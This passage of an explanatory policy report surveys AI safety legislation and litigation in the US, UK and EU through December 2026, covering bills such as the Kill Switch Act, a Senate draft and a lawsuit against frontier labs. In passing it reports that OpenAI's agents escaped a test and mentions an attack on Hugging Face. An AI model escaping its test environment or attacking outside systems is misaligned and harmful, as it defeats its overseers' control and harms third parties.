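Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Their grounds went beyond catastrophe to include national security, civil liberties and protections for workers (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would also have to propose options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation, if testing suggested that it was likely to arise. This requirement resembles an if-then commitment, except that the finding would trigger only proposals.

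Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act in response to a real event, within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had escaped a test (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, 2026). Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The warnings brought attention to these bills but cannot have prompted them.

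Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action after Coxon's post. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes Moran, Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, asking for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking", and an unnamed senior Democrat saying of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". Republican leaders showed little urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

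The Senate draft was the most surprising proposal because John Thune, the Republican majority leader, helped negotiate it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. These provisions resemble the parts of SB 1047 that California dropped. The negotiators had not published a text and disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

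Ted Cruz, another negotiator, said the bill would address biological or nuclear threats, according to Semafor. A bill limited to those threats would not cover loss of control, the danger that the July attack had made more credible. But it would be easier to justify under Parson's test of whether the harm is familiar.

OpenAI announced in the same week that it wanted mandatory national safety requirements. Its support is some evidence that developers could accept such rules. But a federal law that overrode state laws would spare OpenAI from complying with several of them, so OpenAI had a reason to want one regardless of what it believed about the danger. OpenAI also backed California's auditor law around the time Newsom's office announced that he had signed it, when its support could no longer affect the outcome.

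People also disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the Great American AI Act does too little about advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research group, opposes the draft as written but thinks a version that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat stronger powers would be an excellent first step.

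### Where matters stand in December 2026

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Thune and Cruz will then no longer decide what the Senate and its commerce committee consider, so their draft may not survive in its present form.

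AI safety has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. In a letter to the two candidates, Senator John Hickenlooper asked for a plan to prevent consequences "both profound and irreversible" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wants outside evaluation of models and would consider banning recursive self-improvement. One candidate, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan to require independent evaluation and hold developers liable for the risks they create (Giella, 2026).

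Hickenlooper and Van Hollen both favor outside evaluation, but for different reasons. Hickenlooper cites irreversibility and the warnings of experts, while Van Hollen relies more on hacking and weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure, which are easier to document. Legislators can evidently agree on a measure without agreeing on which danger is worst.

House members from both parties are forming a caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The article cites a poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, and quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, who expects the industry to write its own rules because it pays for politicians' campaigns.

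Any new law will probably need Republican support. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 if every senator votes. Trump has said that some regulation is necessary, so a modest law is possible, but a pause seems very unlikely while he is in office.

### A British proposal and an American lawsuit

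On November 30, 2026, the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham named loss of control as his main reason more plainly than SB 53 or the EU Act does, but he proposed a set of international principles, with a British AI law to come later, if at all.

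The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have asked for far more. On November 12 they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

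Courts can forbid conduct that threatens harm, but this suit faces unusual obstacles. A private plaintiff can use California's unfair competition law only if it has already lost money or property through the practice. An advocacy group can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it spent resources responding, but that is a very small injury to justify halting an industry. The judge might then have to weigh the harm of frontier development against its usefulness without an agency's findings to rely on. The leaders' statements may help show that the companies knew of a possible danger but, like the other warnings, they cannot establish how likely it is.

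### Which grounds became law

The laws in California, New York and the EU all address weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and they rely on whether a harm is foreseeable. Neither the findings in California's SB 53 nor the recitals in the EU AI Act cite a survey estimate of extinction risk, so doubts about those estimates do little to undermine either law. California's legislators also relied heavily on the argument that the public and the government know too little about what developers are doing.

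On these grounds, legislators have required safety plans and incident reports, and in the EU also testing, security and steps to reduce risk. None of the three has adopted a general licensing requirement or a pause. The European Commission can now stop a model, and the Commerce Department did so in June. Governments make these decisions one model at a time, so they can look for evidence about that model. No general ban on unsafe releases has yet taken effect in the United States. Newsom vetoed California's, New York's legislators removed theirs, and the senators' plan to let the government block unsafe models is still a draft.
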